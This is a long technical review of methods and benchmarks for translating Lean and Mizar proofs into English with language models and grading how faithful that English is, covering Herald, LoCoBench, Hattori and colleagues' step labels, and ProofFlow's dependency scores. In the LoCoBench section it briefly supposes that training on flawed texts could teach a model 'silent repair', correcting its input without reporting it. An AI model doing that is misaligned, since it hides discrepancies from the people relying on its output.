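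Their proof that the complex exponential function is its own derivative shows what can happen when the model combines the lines. The task is to show that the error exp(x + h) − exp(x) − h·exp(x) becomes negligible compared with h as h approaches 0. The Lean proof does this by bounding the error by a constant times |h|². In the line-by-line version, the model correctly writes that this bound implies the result. In the combined version, it writes that the two are equivalent, which is not true in general. For example, |h|^1.5 is negligible compared with h near 0, but no constant times |h|² bounds it there. The conclusion still holds, but the equivalence goes beyond what the Lean proof establishes. The combined version also keeps the trivial step 1 < 2 without explaining its purpose.

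Having a model write a complete proof first and then spread it over the Lean code as comments can give much worse results. Gao and colleagues compare Herald with OBT, an earlier dataset made this way. OBT's proof of the same theorem derives the differentiability of the exponential function from its Lipschitz continuity near each point, meaning that the function changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The Lean proof contains no such argument, and the inference is wrong, since |x| is Lipschitz continuous but has no derivative at 0. Another OBT text gives the p-adic norm of p as p⁻ᵖ instead of 1/p. It begins as a proof that this number is less than 1 and concludes that it is greater than 1.

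Gao and colleagues infer that working line by line makes the text follow the proof's strategy, and their examples support this. But their evidence for proofs is a set of case studies, which can show what kinds of errors occur but not how common they are. Five doctoral students in pure mathematics reviewed sample translations over six rounds, but they looked for recurring problems in the statements and turned these into rules for the prompts. Human reviewers also counted 50 errors among 151 outputs that had passed the automatic checks, but those outputs were statements translated from English into Lean.

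### Instructions and a second model

More capable models have made it tempting to replace this machinery with a good prompt. *MerLean* (Ren, Li and Qi, 2026) describes a system in which a model translates papers on quantum computing into Lean, then translates the Lean back into LaTeX without access to the paper. Specialists who don't know Lean can then check whether the code matches the original. The output includes a dependency diagram and highlights any axioms the system had to assume.

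This worked well in one case, where a lemma in an unpublished manuscript kept requiring an axiom and the generated text revealed that a definition lacked a condition its author had taken for granted. But the check depends on the prose being faithful to the code. If the model misunderstands a definition when it writes the Lean, it may misunderstand it the same way when it describes the Lean, and the description could then resemble the paper more than the code does. Withholding the paper reduces this risk, but less so for the two published papers in the experiment, which the model may have seen in training.

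*AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used separate models to write and check the English versions. Its dataset, LoCoBench, contains 18,757 theorems from Mathlib and CSLib (a Lean library for computer science), about 40,000 from the library of Mizar (an older proof assistant), and 71 from a textbook. The textbook theorems were already in English, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the English versions of the rest.

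The prompt for Lean proofs requires a plan first, then the theorem and the proof. The model has to preserve the order and logical structure of the proof, explain intermediate deductions and include any case analysis. Where the proof rewrites something, the model should explain exactly what. It must not "invent mathematical facts absent from the formal proof", and it should put faithfulness above elegance. The prompt for Mizar is similar and requires the model to make every intermediate step explicit.

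These instructions are sensible, but some are hard to follow together. The prompt includes the Lean source but not the proof states, so when the source has only `linarith`, the model must explain a deduction it isn't shown, without inventing anything. The prompt also discourages lemma names in favour of plain descriptions. This makes the text easier to read, but a grader can no longer look up the lemma to check the description.

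For the test set, Jana and colleagues favoured theorems with long Mizar proofs, and the median length ranged from 360 to 685 lines depending on the subject. The median written proof has 708 words, or one to two words per line of Mizar. Much of a Mizar proof is routine, but a written proof that short cannot state every intermediate step.

Jana and colleagues checked the texts with CriticLeanGPT, a model that other researchers had trained to judge whether a Lean formalization captures the meaning of an English statement. Claude revised the texts that CriticLeanGPT rejected, and those that never passed went to manual review. Jana and colleagues argue that a different model is less likely to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the text. They also expect most errors to be omissions or drifts in wording, which a judge can find by comparing the text with the Lean code.

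But the judge was trained on statements in Lean, and here it also had to assess whole proofs, many of them in Mizar. Jana and colleagues themselves say that no reliable check of proof faithfulness exists yet. Repeated revision removes only the errors that the judge can detect. Manual review of the rejected texts misses the rest, because they are in the texts that passed.

### Errors in training data and benchmarks

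Most of these texts are meant to train or test systems that translate English into Lean. *LeanSide* lists Herald and OBT among several widely used datasets built from formal libraries, so a mistake in one of them can affect many later models.

LoCoBench shows how this might happen. In one stage of training, the model learns to predict the original Lean code from the English text. Suppose the Lean proof's assumption p ≤ n appears in the text as p < n. Training then pushes the model to write p ≤ n when given p < n. With enough such examples, it could learn silent repair, which means correcting flaws in its input without reporting them. A later stage rewards the model if its Lean statement is equivalent to the original. If "metric space" were an error in the text, a model that translated it exactly would receive a lower reward than one that guessed the original term.

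Errors can also enter new Lean code. The Mizar theorems have no Lean versions, so Jana and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write some from the English texts. Of 39,123 attempts, 9,428 compiled. A judge then compared the Lean statements with the English ones. If an English statement was wrong and DeepSeek translated it accurately, the two would match, and the comparison would not reveal the error.

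For the Mathlib and CSLib theorems, Jana and colleagues could compare the new Lean statements with the originals. Claude Opus 5 produced 16,570 Lean translations that compiled, and an automatic test found about three-quarters of their statements equivalent to the originals. The remaining quarter doesn't necessarily reflect errors in the English, because some mismatches may come from Claude's translation into Lean, and the test can miss equivalences that are hard to prove automatically.

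In the benchmark, errors in the English statements should lower scores. Two judges each compare a system's Lean statement with the Mizar original and, separately, with the English text, and all four verdicts must be favourable. If the English misstates the theorem, a system should fail the comparison with Mizar if it follows the English, or the comparison with the English if it recovers the original. The best combination of systems solved 79.8% of the test items, so if the judges are accurate, at most about a fifth of the items have a misstated theorem.

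That limit does not apply to the written proofs, because the benchmark doesn't score whether a Lean proof follows the English one. A system can get full marks by ignoring a faulty written proof and finding its own, but may get stuck if it tries to follow the text.

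## Labeling steps and key points by hand

The most direct way to measure logical fidelity is to have a person compare the English with the Lean and record the errors. Hattori and colleagues did this at two points in their pipeline, labeling the model's explanations of single steps and scoring the finished written proofs. Both tests bear directly on fidelity because they concern whole proofs and translation from Lean into English, but they are small and use an old model.

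The researchers took 17 proofs from the first two sections of Shizuo Miyajima's *Calculus I*, a Japanese university textbook, and wrote Lean versions that kept the structure of the originals as far as possible. The Lean proofs relied on 21 lemmas, some from the same book and some as simple as the rule that "A and B" implies "B and A". The step test used all 38 proofs, which have 1,242 steps, or about 33 each. The test of finished texts used only the first 17.

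### Five labels in a fixed order

The first author of the paper, who has a degree in applied mathematics, graded every explanation. The grader looked for four kinds of defect in a fixed order and gave each explanation the label of the first defect found. Here are the labels, with invented examples for the first rewrite in the proof about even numbers:

| Order | Label | The explanation… | Example |
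|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untranslated Expression | contains Lean syntax | "Rewrite the goal with `Nat.add_assoc`." |
| 2 | Misinformation | has an error of logic or content | "By the distributive law, the goal becomes a + b = r + r + s + s." |
| 3 | Insufficient Information | is unclear or leaves out something necessary | "Rearrange the goal." |
| 4 | Unnecessary Mention | includes something redundant or inappropriate | A correct explanation that also defines the natural numbers |
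| 5 | Correct | has none of these defects | "By the associative and commutative laws of addition, the goal becomes a + b = r + r + s + s." |

The order reflects how much harm the researchers expected each defect to do when the model later summarized the steps.

Misinformation covers both altered claims and unsupported steps, and Insufficient Information covers omissions. The labels don't cover problems between steps, so a text with circular reasoning still gets full marks if every explanation is correct on its own.

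Hattori and colleagues compared four versions of the method, with and without the templates and with and without the library of plain-language explanations. These are the results, as percentages of the 1,242 steps:

| Templates | Library | Correct | Misinformation | Insufficient | Unnecessary | Untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 89.05 | 5.15 | 1.50 | 3.87 | 0.40 |
| yes | no | 83.09 | 8.05 | 4.51 | 3.46 | 0.89 |
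| no | yes | 53.95 | 2.50 | 18.80 | 24.40 | 0.40 |
| no | no | 53.22 | 3.54 | 18.44 | 24.48 | 0.32 |

The templates accounted for most of the difference, mainly by preventing vagueness and padding. Padding is a fault of style more than of fidelity. If explanations with unnecessary mentions also count as acceptable, the full method scores 93% and the model without either aid scores 78%, which reduces the gap from 36 percentage points to 15.

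The researchers tested the differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the steps that one version got right and the other got wrong. Adding the library to the templates fixed 123 steps and spoiled 51, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Without templates, it fixed 118 and spoiled 115, so almost a fifth of the steps changed between right and wrong even though the library made no clear difference overall. Some of these changes are probably noise, since the model's wording varies from run to run and a grader may grade similar sentences differently.

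The counts in these tests differ slightly from the table. In one test, 123 steps gained and 51 lost make a net gain of 72, but the table's percentages imply 74. The largest mismatch is 10 steps, too few to change any conclusion. More importantly, McNemar's test treats the steps as independent. Steps from the same proof share variables and lemmas, so one misunderstanding can cause errors in several of them, and the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest.

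The 89% figure may also be too optimistic for other Lean code. The researchers wrote both the templates and the test proofs, and they say the method needs a suitable template for every operation a tactic can perform. More than half of the 38 proofs are of lemmas, some of them trivial. The paper doesn't report separate results for the textbook theorems, whose steps may be harder to explain.

Another weakness is that there was only one grader, who had also helped develop the method. Even a grader who didn't know which version had produced an explanation could often have guessed, because the templates give sentences a recognizable form.

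### Why misinformation rose with templates

The full method produced misinformation in 64 steps (5.15%), compared with 44 (3.54%) for the model without either aid. Hattori and colleagues explain that without templates, the model writes much less about specific variables, hypotheses and theorems, so it has fewer opportunities to get them wrong.

The other columns partly support this. Without either aid, 18.44% of the explanations lacked necessary information, compared with 1.50% for the full method. A rough check is to set aside the explanations that received the labels Insufficient Information or Untranslated Expression and recalculate the share of misinformation among the rest:

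> full method: 64 ÷ 1,218 = 5.3%
>
> neither aid: 44 ÷ 1,009 = 4.4%

That closes almost half of the gap. But the full method adds both templates and a library to the bare model, and the library reduces misinformation. Templates alone have a larger effect. Without the library, they raised misinformation from 3.54% to 8.05%. The same adjustment changes these rates to 4.4% and 8.5%, so vague explanations account for hardly any of the increase.

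Templates may also cause errors in a way that Hattori and colleagues don't mention. The model has to fill every slot in a template, so it may guess when it doesn't understand the theorem that the step uses. This would explain why the library helps, since it gives the model a description for the slot. The untemplated explanations also weren't uniformly short, because about a quarter of them contained something unnecessary. A grader could settle the question by counting the claims in each explanation and reporting errors per claim instead of per step.

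The order of the labels can't explain the rise in misinformation. Only Untranslated Expression comes before Misinformation, and it applied to very few steps. At most 0.40% of the full method's explanations could contain misinformation but carry that earlier label, so the true share with misinformation is between 5.15% and 5.55%. For the model without either aid, it is between 3.54% and 3.86%.

Stopping at the first defect hides more of the defects covered by later labels. For example, an explanation that states a false hypothesis and also leaves out the theorem counts only as misinformation. With the full method, anywhere from 1.50% to 7.05% of explanations could therefore lack necessary information, and anywhere from 3.87% to 10.92% could have unnecessary content. The share of correct explanations is unaffected, because an explanation is correct only if it has no defects. A single label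 also doesn't show how many errors a faulty explanation contains.

Even a low error rate for steps can affect many proofs. The full method's 64 misinformed steps average 1.7 per proof, though they may be concentrated in a few proofs. In *LeanSide*, experts judged 117 of 1,159 steps (about 10%) to be wrong, and 57 of the 137 proofs (42%) contained at least one wrong step, although these were mistakes that people made in their own written proofs.

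A faulty explanation doesn't always lead to an error in the finished text. Summarizing may remove a false statement about a trivial step, or the model may correct an error using mathematics from its training. The model may also repeat the error in better prose. Hattori and colleagues didn't trace individual errors from the steps into the finished proofs, so their figures don't show how often each of these happens.

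### Key points from the textbook

To evaluate the finished texts, the researchers went back to the 17 textbook proofs and listed what each one should mention. They looked for five kinds of key point:

- definitions of variables and constants
- statements of intermediate results
- proofs of those results
- methods, such as proof by contradiction
- theorems and lemmas that the proof uses

Some key points combined several of these, for example "uses contradiction to prove A". A text got full credit for such a point only if it conveyed every part. There were 108 key points, or about 6.4 per proof. A text earned one point for mentioning a key point correctly, half a point if the mention was correct but incomplete, and nothing if it omitted the key point or reasoned incorrectly.

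Hattori and colleagues scored two versions of each text. In one, the model summarized the steps from the leaves of the proof tree up, a method they call recursive summarization. In the other, it received the explanations of all the steps at once.

| | Full credit | Half credit | No credit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recursive summarization | 87 | 11 | 10 | (87 + 5.5) ÷ 108 = 0.856 |
| Without it | 85 | 10 | 13 | (85 + 5) ÷ 108 = 0.833 |

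The paper gives the first score as 0.857, probably because of a rounding slip. The two scores differ by two and a half key points across all 17 proofs. The comparison hardly depends on how much credit a partial mention earns. The scores would be 0.907 and 0.880 with full credit, and 0.806 and 0.787 with no credit.

This measures coverage, but the essential points come from the textbook instead of the Lean proof. The two should be similar here because the researchers followed the textbook when they wrote the Lean. Where they differ, a text can lose credit for describing the Lean accurately, or gain credit for an argument that only the textbook contains. The method also can't score a text whose Lean source has no textbook counterpart, as is usual when a proof first appears as code.

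The "no credit" column counts texts that never mention a lemma together with texts that misuse it, so we can't tell from the 10 and the 13 how often the model reasoned incorrectly.

### The infimum of the positive numbers

Hattori and colleagues also looked for problems that the score doesn't measure. They found added reasoning, substantial inconsistencies or both in four of the 17 texts written without recursive summarization. They found no significant deviations from the Lean proofs and no logical breakdowns in the texts written with it. The example they publish is the theorem that the infimum of the positive real numbers is 0.

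The textbook proof starts from the fact that 0 is a lower bound of P, so inf P ≥ 0. Suppose that inf P > 0. Then half of inf P is positive, so it belongs to P. No member of P can be smaller than inf P, so half of inf P is at least inf P. This is possible only if inf P ≤ 0, which contradicts the supposition.

With recursive summarization, the model wrote a longer version of the same argument, adding, among other things, that P is nonempty because it contains 1. The researchers describe some of the text as redundant, and the textbook doesn't mention that P is nonempty. But a set of real numbers has an infimum only if it is nonempty and bounded below, so this remark probably comes from the Lean proof. If so, it is faithful to the source, though redundant compared with the textbook.

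The text generated without recursive summarization also shows that P is nonempty and that 0 is a lower bound, then states that the infimum exists. It proves by contradiction that inf P ≤ 0, but the "prior conclusion" that inf P ≥ 0 never appears, so half of the proof is missing.

The researchers also object to a sentence that departs from the original reasoning, apparently the one that reaches the contradiction. In the textbook, half of inf P must be at least inf P, so inf P ≤ 0, whereas in the generated text, half of inf P is less than inf P, so inf P can't be a lower bound. Both versions use the same two facts, and most mathematicians would consider them the same argument.

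The breakdown is real but easy to repair using the fact that 0 is a lower bound. If the other three texts have similar faults, "substantial" is a strong word for those faults. The faults in those texts may be worse, though, since this theorem has one of the shorter proofs and is convenient to print.

The example also shows why the coverage score barely changes when a text has a serious fault. Here is a possible list of key points for the textbook proof, written for illustration, with the credit that a reasonable grader might give:

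| Key point | With recursive summarization | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| P is the set of positive real numbers | 1 | 1 |
| 0 is a lower bound of P | 1 | 1 |
| Therefore inf P ≥ 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Suppose that inf P > 0, to reach a contradiction | 1 | 1 |
| Half of inf P belongs to P | 1 | 1 |
| This contradicts the fact that inf P is a lower bound | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 out of 6 | 5½ out of 6 |

The text states that inf P ≥ 0 without deriving it, so it loses half a point, or one point if the grader is strict. Over all 108 key points, that lowers the score by 0.005 or 0.009. Added reasoning usually doesn't lower the score. If the text also claimed that P contains its infimum, it would contradict itself, because 0 is not positive. It would still score 5½ out of 6, since no key point covers that claim.

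The researchers found problems in 24% of the texts written without recursive summarization, although the scores alone (0.857 and 0.833) suggest that it hardly matters. The comparison supports reporting logical errors separately from coverage, but it is too small to show that recursive summarization prevents these errors.

### How strong four against zero is

Each theorem has two texts, so the appropriate test compares them in pairs. In four pairs, only the text written without recursive summarization had a problem. In the other 13, neither did, and those pairs give no information about which method is better. If the methods were equally prone to these problems, each of the four pairs could have gone either way, like a coin toss. The probability that all four would go the same way is:

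> p = 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125

A difference at least this lopsided would therefore occur by chance about one time in eight, so it isn't statistically significant by the usual standard of p < 0.05. Five pairs in the same direction wouldn't be enough either (p = 0.0625), but six would (p = 0.031).

The rates themselves are just as uncertain. With four problems in 17 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 7% to 50%. With none in 17, it runs from 0% to about 20%. Recursive summarization could therefore produce a faulty text one time in six and still produce none in a test of 17.

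A moderately larger test could show whether recursive summarization makes a difference. If the true rates are 4 in 17 without it and zero with it, a test with 17 proofs has only about a 19% chance of producing the six pairs needed for a significant result. With 40 proofs, the chance is about 93%.

Hattori and colleagues also describe the two groups in different terms. They report that the texts written with recursive summarization had no "significant deviations", but for the others they count every text that "included reasoning not in the original proof". A small addition might therefore count against a text in the second group but not in the first. The paper gives rules for awarding key points but none for deciding whether a deviation is significant.

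It also does not count the two defects separately. The infimum proof has a breakdown, but the other three faulty texts may contain only harmless additions.

The published examples are another reason to doubt that the full method is free of such errors. Besides the 17 textbook proofs, the paper prints four texts that the full method generated from Lean proofs with no textbook version. The text on closed balls states a false theorem, the text on Heron's formula contains a made-up reason, and the text on primes has p < n instead of p ≤ n.

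The fourth concerns a problem from the 1972 International Mathematical Olympiad. Two functions f and g satisfy f(x + y) + f(x − y) = 2f(x)g(y) for all x and y, f is nonzero somewhere, and |f(x)| ≤ 1 for all x. The problem is to prove that |g(y)| ≤ 1 for all y. The opening sentence of the generated proof leaves out the assumption that f is nonzero somewhere. Without it, the claim is false. If f is 0 everywhere and g is 2 everywhere, both sides of the equation are 0, but |g(y)| is greater than 1. The proof later uses a point where f is nonzero, so the argument still works.

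All four texts therefore contain at least a small error, and those about closed balls and Heron's formula contain serious ones. These errors make it hard to take "none in 17" as evidence that the method eliminates errors, although four examples can't establish an error rate and these proofs may be harder to translate than those in the first sections of a calculus textbook.

### Did long inputs cause the errors?

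Hattori and colleagues suggest that the model's "limited input window" probably contributed to the errors. Without recursive summarization, the model receives all the steps at once, and they argue that the longer input makes it more likely to lose or invent information.

The input can't have exceeded the model's context window, which is 1,047,576 tokens (word fragments) according to OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-4.1 mini*. If each explanation were 100 tokens, or about 75 words, an average proof of 33 steps would need 3,300 tokens, less than 0.5% of the window. All 1,242 explanations together would fill about 12% of it.

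A weaker version of the explanation is more plausible. A model may use a long input less well than a short one even when both fit. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* reports that GPT-4.1 mini could find a single hidden fact anywhere in an input of up to a million tokens. But on a task that required following connections through a large graph, it scored 61.7% when the input was shorter than 128,000 tokens and 15.0% when it was longer. Following a proof is more like tracing connections than finding one fact. However, even the shorter of these inputs could be many times longer than a list of 33 explanations, so the drop at 128,000 tokens is weak evidence about this experiment.

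Models can also get worse at much shorter lengths, and may do so even when they find the right information, as the title of *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) indicates. Length may therefore have contributed.

The experiment can't show how large that part was, because recursive summarization also gives the model information about the proof's structure. When the model works up the tree, it receives the steps that prove each intermediate claim as a separate group, whereas when it receives everything at once, it has to work out which steps belong together. Hattori and colleagues likewise attribute the errors to the model's failure to grasp the structure of the proof.

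The structural explanation fits the infimum example better. The proof is short, and the missing step is an intermediate conclusion, inf P ≥ 0, that the rest of the argument depends on. If this conclusion has its own branch in the tree, the model has to write a proof of it before moving on.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the model all the steps at once but arranging them as an indented outline that shows which steps support which claim. Structure would be the likely cause if the errors disappeared, and length would be a better candidate if they remained.

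### Newer measurements

GPT-4.1-mini is far behind current models. In OpenAI's launch tests in April 2025, it scored 49.6% on a US high-school mathematics competition, while models now prove research theorems. On January 14, 2027, OpenAI will shut down the version that Hattori and colleagues used, which leaves little time to repeat their experiment exactly. A current model would probably score higher on both tests, but the closest studies from 2026 don't measure how much higher.

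Jana and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, for the same task, but they didn't have people score the fidelity of its English proofs. They say language models translate far more accurately from formal to natural language than the other way around, but the two studies they cite for this are from 2022 and 2023.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) provides far more labels, covering 152,005 steps in 10,634 proofs, but they concern validity. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes each English step together with a Lean step meant to carry it out, so there is no finished Lean proof for the English to follow. Lean checks the formal steps in order, and each English step is labeled with the result for its Lean step. After the first failure, every later step counts as incorrect, even if it is sound, so the share of incorrect steps depends heavily on where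 the first failure occurs.

When a proof compiles, a second model checks whether the English agrees with the Lean, and the researchers discard proofs where the two disagree. The discarded proofs would be useful evidence about fidelity, but the paper doesn't count them separately. The researchers started with about 17,800 theorems, and 13,940 produced a labeled proof. Disagreements account for at most the remaining 22%, which also includes badly posed theorems, malformed outputs and syntax errors that the model couldn't repair.

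A failed Lean step doesn't always mean that the English proof is wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to look for errors in a sample of the English proofs without seeing the labels. It found no error in 20 of the 47 sampled proofs that they had labeled incorrect based on Lean's results. They then removed the kinds of failure that most often came from the formalization alone.

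Two studies of translation into Lean have better designs for human or model grading. Mao and colleagues recruited 14 outside reviewers and gave each 10 of Euclid's propositions, with two anonymous Lean versions of each proof. In a separate evaluation, a language model used a rubric with five scores, for the proof's objects, the steps it covers, its structure, the results it cites, and its assumptions. A proof that mentions every step but connects them wrongly could score high for steps and low for structure, whereas the key-point method would combine the two.

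*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) introduces a benchmark of labeled links between passages of text and the corresponding regions of Lean code. One passage can correspond to several separate pieces of code. The benchmark also covers content missing from the translation and passages whose meaning the available material doesn't settle. The five labels have no option for unsettled meaning, so their grader had to call every explanation either correct or defective.

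## Comparing the dependencies of the two proofs

A dependency graph shows which steps of a proof rely on which, with an arrow from each step to every later step that uses it. The five labels and the key points don't record this. If the graphs of the Lean proof and the written proof differ, the written proof may have changed a dependency even if its claims match the source.

As an example, Cabral, Do and colleagues (2026), in *ProofFlow*, use the theorem that the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. Here are the steps of the written proof, with one reasonable choice of arrows:

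| Step | Claim | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | n is odd | nothing |
| L1 | n = 2k + 1 for some integer k | Assumption |
| L2 | n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 | L1 |
| L3 | n² = 4k(k + 1) + 1 | L2 |
| L4 | k(k + 1) is even | L1, which introduces k |
| L5 | k(k + 1) = 2m for some integer m | L4 |
| L6 | n² = 8m + 1 | L3 and L5 |
| Conclusion | n² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8 | L6 |

In the text, L3 comes from factoring L2. When one version of the ProofFlow system translated the proof into Lean, it derived L3 from L1 instead, working out the square again. The claims were the same and the new argument for L3 was sound, but nothing used L2 any more. Deleting L2 would not break the Lean proof, but it would remove the text's stated reason for L3.

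### From a text to a graph

ProofFlow translates written proofs into Lean, the reverse of informalization. In the first stage, a language model divides the text into four types of node: the theorem's conditions, definitions, lemmas (intermediate claims) and the theorem's solutions (its conclusions). For each node, the model records the original wording, the nodes it depends on, and a self-contained statement that repeats any assumptions it needs.

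The system then checks that no node depends on a later one, that the graph has no cycles, and that every node except the conclusions has an outgoing arrow. If a check fails, the model has to improve the graph. These checks concern only the graph's shape, so the graph would pass if the model gave L3 arrows from both L1 and L2, even though the text uses only L2.

In the second stage, a model writes a Lean statement for each node, and in the third, another model proves the lemmas and conclusions. Each one receives as hypotheses only the nodes it depends on. L3 might become:

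```lean
lemma L3 (n k : ℤ) (L2 : n^2 = 4*k^2 + 4*k + 1) :
    n^2 = 4*k*(k + 1) + 1 := by
  rw [L2]
  ring
```

This proof can't use L1, because n = 2k + 1 is not among its hypotheses. In an ordinary Lean proof, the proof of a claim introduced with `have` can use everything before it. The version of ProofFlow that took the shortcut likewise gave each lemma all the earlier steps.

The restriction rules out extra arrows, but a proof can still leave some of its hypotheses unused. Mathlib contains the theorem that k(k + 1) is even, so a model could prove L5 from the library and ignore L4.

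### Calculating ProofScore

ProofScore gives each node three marks, multiplies them, and averages the products over all n nodes:

> ProofScore = (1/n) × the sum of (faithfulness × compilation × dependencies)

To score faithfulness, a model splits the node's English statement and its Lean version into components, and a model grader rates how well they match. The score is 1 if everything matches, 0 if any component has a major inconsistency, and in between if there are only minor inconsistencies. The compilation score is 1 if Lean accepts the node's code and 0 otherwise. The dependency score is 1 if the node uses exactly the steps it uses in an accepted graph, and 0 otherwise.

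Suppose that a translation of the odd-number proof takes the shortcut from L1 to L3, has a minor inconsistency in L5, and fails to prove the conclusion:

| Node | Faithfulness | Compilation | Dependencies | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption, L1, L2, L4, L6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 each |
| L3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Conclusion | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The score is (5 + 0 + 0.8 + 0) ÷ 8 = 0.725. L2 gets full marks because its own inputs are right, even though nothing uses it, and the whole penalty falls on L3. The shortcut lowers the score as much as the failed conclusion does, although only the failure leaves the theorem unproved. A single average doesn't distinguish these faults, so a useful report would also give the three marks separately.

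### Scores on 184 problems

Cabral and colleagues tested ProofFlow on ProofFlowBench, their collection of 184 undergraduate theorems with written proofs, in subjects such as number theory, real analysis and probability. Language models drafted a dependency graph for each proof and people checked it. The graphs average 8.4 nodes.

The researchers compared ProofFlow with two existing approaches. One translates a whole proof in a single request, and the other translates one step at a time, with every earlier step available. The preprint, Cabral and colleagues (2025), and the published version report different scores for these two:

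| Approach | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| ProofFlow, dependencies enforced | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| ProofFlow, dependencies not enforced | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Whole proof at once | 0.123 | 0.279 |
| One step at a time | 0.072 | 0.046 |

The whole-proof score more than doubled after the researchers replaced an unnamed commercial model with Goedel-Prover-V2, which specializes in Lean proofs. The share of proofs that compiled rose from 14% to 57%, compared with 37.5% for ProofFlow.

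The researchers graded the two existing approaches only on faithfulness and compilation, so the scores contain little information about dependencies. They also graded each whole-proof translation as one unit, so a single compilation error reduced its score to 0, while a ProofFlow translation with one bad step kept the credit for its other steps.

The two versions of ProofFlow make a better comparison, but the difference of 0.128 between their scores is not all due to dependencies. The researchers also looked for errors in translating and proving each step, without checking which earlier steps it used. They found no error in 53.3% of steps when the system enforced dependencies and 42.8% when it didn't. Enforcement seems to have helped the models translate and prove steps, perhaps by leaving out irrelevant hypotheses. With models that didn't reason at length before answering, the two versions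 scored almost the same, 0.355 and 0.347.

Much of the score also rests on the judgment of language models:

| What the score needs | Dependencies enforced | Dependencies not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| The steps and arrows of the text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Faithfulness | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Compilation | Lean | Lean |
| Dependencies | always 1, by construction | Claude Sonnet 4 |

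The score of 0.545 therefore assumes the arrows are right. If Gemini misreads the text and builds a wrong graph, the Lean proof follows that graph without lowering the score. Comparing Gemini's graphs with the ones people checked would show how often this happens, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Optimization for Multi-Agent Proof Autoformalization*, later ran several systems on the same 184 problems. Instead of ProofScore, they had a model grader decide whether the Lean code was faithful to each step of the text:

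| System | Compiles | Faithful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofBridge, a model trained for this task | 92.9% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ProofFlow | 36.4% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Codex, translating the whole proof directly | 25.0% | 32.6% | 21.2% |
| TOMAP, Liu and colleagues' own system | 63.6% | 51.1% | 40.2% |

ProofBridge shows that a high compilation rate is weak evidence that translations follow the text. ProofFlow did worse on the combined measure than Codex, which had no explicit graph, so enforcing a graph isn't enough to make a translation faithful. TOMAP also divides the proof into steps with recorded dependencies, but it revises the division several times before translating. The quality of the steps seems to matter at least as much as the dependencies between them.

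### Starting from the Lean proof

To test a written proof against its Lean source, graders can reverse the comparison. This is an adaptation of ProofFlow's method, not an established test:

1. List the claims in the Lean proof and match them with the claims in the text.
2. Extract the arrows between these claims from the Lean proof.
3. Have a person or model infer the arrows from the text without seeing the Lean.
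4. Compare the two sets of arrows.

The third step withholds the Lean proof from the model, because a model that had seen it might silently replace a wrong reason in the text with the right one, which would hide the error.

Suppose the Lean proof about odd numbers derives L3 directly from L1, while the written proof obtains L3 by factoring L2. Each graph has eight arrows, and they share seven. The arrow from L2 to L3 is only in the written proof's graph, and the arrow from L1 to L3 is only in the Lean proof's graph. The analogue of support is the fraction of the written proof's arrows that are also in the Lean proof, which is 7/8. The analogue of coverage is the fraction of the Lean proof's arrows that are also in the written proof, which is also 7/8.

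Two of ProofFlow's checks would have to change for a fidelity test. ProofFlow sends a graph with a cycle or an unused step back to the model for improvement, which makes sense when the aim is a usable Lean proof. In a fidelity test, the cycle or unused step may be the fault that graders are looking for, so they should record it and leave the graph unchanged.

There are several ways to extract arrows from Lean. The tree that Hattori and colleagues build from a proof's syntax records which steps belong to which intermediate goal, but not which facts a step uses, so it is not enough. In the proof about even numbers, the final `exact` uses the equation `key`, which the `have` step proved, but the tree puts the two steps side by side under the theorem with no link between them.

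*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) compares the proof states before and after each tactic to find which propositions the tactic introduces and uses. Its system generates a Lean version of a written proof and links the two, so that readers can click on a claim in the text and see what it depends on. On the one proof with a reported count, the system recovered 19 of 22 dependency arrows correctly. But it copies the Lean proof's arrows onto the text instead of inferring the text's own, so it would show readers the Lean proof's reason for a claim even if the text gave a different one.

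Kambhamettu and colleagues consider the proof term a more principled source. Existing tools, such as LeanGraph (described in *TheoremGraph* by Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), already read terms to find which theorems a proof cites. To get arrows within a single proof, graders could turn each `have` claim into a separate lemma or trace its name through the term. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) explains that a term contains both the results a mathematician would cite and items that Lean inserts automatically, such as conversions between number types. Graders would have to discard many of these inserted items.

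### Errors that the arrows reveal

The comparison can expose a wrong reason for a true claim. For example, the generated text on Heron's formula justifies 2ab ≥ 0 by a sine, while the `positivity` tactic works from the factors 2, a and b. The comparison can also detect circular reasoning, as in the faulty version of the primes proof, because the arrows form a loop that a program can find.

Evidence that such checks find real mistakes comes from blueprints, which are documents for planning large Lean projects. A blueprint gives definitions, theorems and proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and its authors traditionally declare by hand which results each of these uses. *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that infers these dependencies from the Lean code, and tries it on five existing projects.

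The blueprint for Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, contained a theorem that nothing used, because the Lean proof relied on a related one. The blueprint for a project on Brownian motion had the opposite mistake: it lacked a dependency arrow, so a lemma looked unused when it wasn't. These arrows connect whole theorems, not steps within a proof, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how many mismatches they found. Some mismatches may be old plans that nobody updated. Still, comparing a blueprint with its Lean proof is close to what a fidelity test needs, on a larger scale.

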